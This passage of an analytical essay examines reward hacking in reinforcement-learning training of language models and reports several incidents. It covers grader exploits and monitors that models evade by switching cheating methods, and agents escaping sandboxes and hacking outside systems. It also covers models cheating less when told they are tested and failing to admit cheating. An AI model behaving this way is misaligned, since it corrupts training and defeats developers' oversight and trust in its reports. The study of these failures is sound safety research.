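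Designers can sometimes rule out this kind of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for its corrected reward never does worse than the policy it started from. Even uncorrected proxies don't always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built faulty proxies and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings.

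Real graders have many flaws, though. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) identified eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents, then built a system that sends coding agents to look for them in benchmarks. Premise 1 is therefore a safe assumption for a large collection of training environments, but it needs checking for any single one.

### A password that nobody could guess

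Premise 2 is easy to satisfy. A language model samples each token from a probability distribution that gives every possible token some chance, although some sampling methods exclude the least likely ones. Almost any answer that a grader would wrongly accept therefore has a positive p.

An agent's chance of finding an exploit can be too small to matter in practice, even though Prime Intellect writes that a pattern with a nonzero probability is "on the trajectory to amplification". For example, a grader might give full marks to any answer containing a secret password of 128 random bits. An agent could type the password by chance, but there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible passwords. An agent that makes one guess per episode for a trillion (10¹²) episodes has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of finding it. A 95 percent chance would require about 10³⁹ episodes, which would take over two billion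 times the age of the universe at a trillion episodes per second.

Now suppose an engineer leaves the password in a file that the agent can read, with the same grader and an equally random password. If the agent opens the file in one episode out of 1,000, and then copies the contents into its answer one time in 100, p is 10⁻⁵. That is more than 10³³ times as high as before, and the agent has a 95 percent chance of finding the exploit within 300,000 episodes.

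Some cases fall in between. For example, the engineer might calculate the password from the second of the day when the grader started, which leaves only 86,400 possibilities. The table assumes that the agent tries one such password in every 1,000 episodes.

| Source of the password | p | Chance of discovery in 50,000 episodes | Chance of discovery in 10¹² episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with no way to read it | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 3 × 10⁻²⁷ |
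| Calculated from the starting time | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0006 | almost 1 |
| Random, but in a readable file | 10⁻⁵ | 0.39 | almost 1 |

Partial credit would also change the result. If the grader gave a slightly higher score for each correct bit, a systematic search could change one bit at a time, keep the changes that helped, and find the whole password in at most 129 attempts.

The file also matters for amplification, because reading it works every time. If the grader generates a new random password for every episode, a lucky guess reinforces a string that will never work again, so the agent discovers an exploit but can't make a habit of it.

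A defender of the argument could fairly reply that real flaws are rarely as hard to find as a 128-bit password, since most known grader exploits need only a few ordinary steps, such as editing a test file. Capable agents can also reach things their designers thought were out of reach. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the agents got out of a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability. Anyone estimating p from a list of the files in the sandbox would have put it near zero.

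That reply makes premise 3 plausible for many exploits, but premise 3 still doesn't follow from premise 1. Even for exploits that agents do reach, there are often too few episodes to make discovery certain. In the main Q*bert experiment, the agent learned to use the blinking platforms in only one run in three.

### Whether the exploit pays

Premise 4 is easiest to satisfy when honest work gets no reward, as on broken training tasks that no correct solution can pass. Anthropic has found that environments contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour when they are vulnerable to cheating or can't be solved without it.

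When honest work earns reward, an exploit's advantage depends largely on whether it replaces that work or adds to its reward. Overwriting a test replaces the work, so it gains nothing on problems the model always solves. But if a judge scores answers higher for containing a certain word, the model can add the word to a correct answer and earn extra reward even after mastering the task. This is why the hidden words in Prime Intellect's experiments spread quickly even when the visible task was trivial.

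Prime Intellect recommends tasks of moderate difficulty, on which honest progress competes with the exploit. This protection probably fades as the model improves and moderate tasks become easy, so the designers would have to keep supplying harder ones.

Agents also leave some profitable exploits unused. Only two of eight models in the Countdown-Code experiment learned to cheat through RL alone. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, a 3-billion-parameter model received a hidden reward for the word "silver" and a prompt that said it could optimise for any scoring pattern. It still hadn't adopted the word after 100 steps, but the same model did within 66 steps when the prompt left out that statement. Thaman offered 13 finished models the same shortcuts, and one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never took any.

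These cases show that an exploit can be within reach and earn high reward without becoming the model's dominant behavior in the time available. They don't show that the exploits would have stayed unused forever, since a model that ignores an exploit for 100 steps might start using it by step 500.

### Repairing graders

The first four premises describe an agent and a fixed environment, but developers also watch the training and make changes. Whether they fix an exploit before the agent finds it depends on how quickly each happens. Suppose an environment runs 10,000 episodes a day and the agent has a probability p = 10⁻⁵ of finding an exploit in each episode. If the developers repair the flaw after three days, there is a 26 percent chance that the agent has already found it. If they take 30 days, the chance is 95 percent.

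Anthropic's statement of 31 August 2026 describes in unusual detail how the company fell behind in this race and then tried to catch up. In February its staff noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The model also repeatedly gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty, by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic threw away three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the environments.

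Rolling back a model undoes the damage from an exploit and removes what the model learned about it, while the developers still know about the exploit. A reset similarly undoes damage to an environment while the agent keeps what it learned. Rollback works only if somebody notices the exploit and still has a copy of the model from before the exploit spread.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them. A person had to judge every environment the automated review flagged, and exploits and faulty set-ups began to appear faster than they were repaired. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the software behind them, required environments to follow an agreed specification, and made every repaired environment pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze it flagged over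 10 percent of its environments, some of which contained exploits while others were broken or misconfigured.

Flaws still got through, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment of those incidents, it wrote that reducing reward hacking in RL gets harder as models advance.

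To see what might happen without repairs, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that repairs matter, but weaker evidence of how often exploits take over in ordinary training, because Anthropic chose environments with loopholes already known to work.

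### Screening rollouts

Developers can also leave the flaw in place and look for attempts that use it. Suppose a monitor catches an exploit with probability d and takes away its reward of 1. The exploit then earns 1 − d on average. If the policy's average reward is 0.5, the exploit earns less than average once the monitor catches more than half of the attempts that use it. On a hard task where the policy averages only 0.05, the monitor must catch more than 95 percent of them.

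This calculation assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every version of the exploit. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) tested what happens when the monitor is more likely to catch some versions than others. The experiment used Countdown-Code puzzles and an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained to imitate some examples of cheating. Before RL, the model cheated in 4.7 percent of its attempts. It replaced the test with one that always passed in 2.0 percent of attempts, and removed the rule that each number may be used only once in 1.6 percent.

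The monitor detected only replaced tests, so at first it caught a little over 40 percent of the cheating. When Ward and colleagues penalised what it caught, the model stopped replacing tests and learned to remove the rule instead, in about 26 percent of its attempts. The monitor then caught nothing, so a developer relying on it could have concluded that the model was honest. A larger or smaller penalty gave much the same result.

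Their own method uses the monitor without changing the reward. They add two sets of extra neurons to the model. When the monitor flags an attempt, training updates only one set, which the researchers delete at the end. Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of its attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before RL.

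With this method, the proxy score stays corrupt during training because exploits still earn full reward, but the finished model is clean. A developer could therefore leave the loophole open, failing to meet premise 5 in that sense, and still avoid most of the harm.

### Stopping the run in time

A monitor can also trigger a pause. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has new tools that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pause the activity if nobody resolves the alert within that time. Anthropic has built something similar.

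A reaction time of thirty minutes could be too slow for a small model. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word typically went from almost never appearing to appearing in half of the answers within about 20 steps. A 100-step run took about half an hour, so this rise would have taken about six minutes. Large models usually need much longer for each step, which gives people more time to react.

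Prime Intellect also looked for signs of a takeover in the reward. In every run where the hidden word took over, the variance of the hidden reward within groups of attempts peaked within two steps of the takeover. The peak can't give an early warning, though. The variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is always highest when half of the attempts earn it, and Prime Intellect defined the takeover as the point where half of the answers contained the word.

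A forecast made before training would give developers more time. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to identify the problems that contributed most to hacking, then confirmed in real training runs that acting on this information delayed the exploit and improved honest performance. They suggest such forecasts partly because they doubt that anyone can fix every loophole in advance as training environments get more complex.

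### How often the newest models cheat

Cawley's TechRadar article *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (6 December 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's rates with others that Faisal and InternetUA took from the same test.

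| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these companies use RL, so the spread suggests that exploitation depends heavily on how a company trains its models. But the scores are averages over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score only 4 percent. The test also counts behaviour that has little to do with graders. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that was supposed to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

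A low rate can also mean that a model has learned to recognise tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34 percent of attempts. When the prompt also said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same sentence lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 still exploited an accidental flaw in the grader of another task. peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative.

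Tests on cybersecurity tasks look worse. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder gives rates for five models, from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 percent of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, but with a few hundred runs per model, this difference could be chance.

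*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, all but one model cheated. A prompt that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under one of the stricter prompts.

All of these tests involve finished models, so a low rate doesn't show that exploits were rare in training. It could also result from repaired graders, separate honesty training, or the model recognising the test.

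### Finding an exploit and ruining the measure

People who say that an exploit will corrupt a measure may mean that the agent will find that particular exploit, that it will find some exploit, or that the measure will stop tracking the intended goal. Each claim requires different evidence.

The password shows that a particular exploit can exist without being likely to be found. It is much easier to believe that an agent will find some exploit, because designers who leave one flaw have often left others. If the grader with the secret password also accepts an empty answer, the agent will probably find that flaw and never need the password. But this depends on which other flaws exist, so the password's existence alone doesn't imply that the agent will find an exploit.

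Finding an exploit may do little to distort a model's score. The distortion depends on how many tasks the exploit works on and how often the model uses it. An exploit that works on 2 percent of the tasks can raise the score above the model's honest success rate by at most 2 percentage points, but if it works on every task, even a perfect score may be no evidence of honest success.

Kouremetis's results fall between these extremes. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent honestly. The score still carried some information about ability. But cheating inflated some models' scores up to fivefold and others' hardly at all, so comparing two models by their scores could easily mislead.

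A measure can also gradually stop tracking its goal, without the model discovering a particular exploit. If a judge slightly prefers longer answers, training can make answers a little longer at every step until they are no longer useful.

### Gradual pressure and sudden takeover

According to Campbell's law, the more an indicator is used, the more it is corrupted. Under GRPO, the nearest equivalent to raising the stakes is scaling up the rewards, but multiplying every reward by ten leaves the update unchanged because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation.

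The number of episodes does matter, but its effect is like a threshold. For an exploit with a constant p, a roughly 60-fold increase in episodes raises the chance of discovery from 5 to 95 percent. That is a narrow range when designers may not know p to within a factor of a million. Once the agent has found the exploit, self-reinforcing growth can take it from a small share of the attempts to nearly all of them. Skalse and colleagues cite two sets of experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

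People respond more gradually because each person decides separately whether to cheat. Many of the Chicago teachers didn't change students' answer sheets, even though they surely knew how. An RL run normally trains a single policy, and every copy of it has the same tendencies.

Total corruption can still grow gradually when many exploits each have their own threshold. In the earlier example of ten exploits, each ten times rarer than the last, running ten times as many episodes added only about one discovery on average. If each exploit were in a different environment, a company that looked only at the total would see corruption grow slowly with the amount of training, much as Campbell described, although each affected environment would have changed abruptly.

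### Exploitation by default, or only under some conditions

Some researchers treat exploitation as the normal result of optimising an imperfect reward. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned reward functions may be better as aids to training than as goals to optimise. Ward and colleagues write that perfect reward functions are impossible in practice and that even slight errors can lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. In all their RL experiments, ordinary GRPO ended with a high rate of hacking. But they chose settings where this happens so they could test a remedy, so we can't use those runs to estimate how common hacking is.

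Others think exploitation depends on how training goes. Prime Intellect calls it "a dynamics problem", because the same reward led to quick hacking, slow hacking or none within 100 steps, depending on the task or prompt. Deng and colleagues found large differences between training recipes that started from the same policy. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI found that cheating did not track a model's capability, and it thinks the cause is how developers train and align each model.

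The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different time spans in mind. If the grader never changes and training goes on indefinitely, Prime Intellect's account implies that any exploit with a positive p and a lasting advantage will eventually take over. If training stops after a few hundred steps, or the developers repair the grader every week, whether an exploit takes over depends on the details of the task and the learning rule. The experiments in which agents missed an open loophole were mostly short and used small models, so they are stronger evidence against the claim that corruption is near-certain in a given run than against the claim that it is near-certain eventually.

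They do disagree about where developers should put their effort. If exploitation is the default, changing the order or difficulty of the tasks only delays it, and developers need better graders or ways to remove bad behavior after training. If it depends mainly on the training conditions, a delay may be enough, because the exploit only has to be held off until the run ends. Deng and colleagues roughly doubled the time before hacking became dominant by reordering the problems. That would be enough for a run that was about to end, but developers who want to train for ten times as long would still have to find the loophole.
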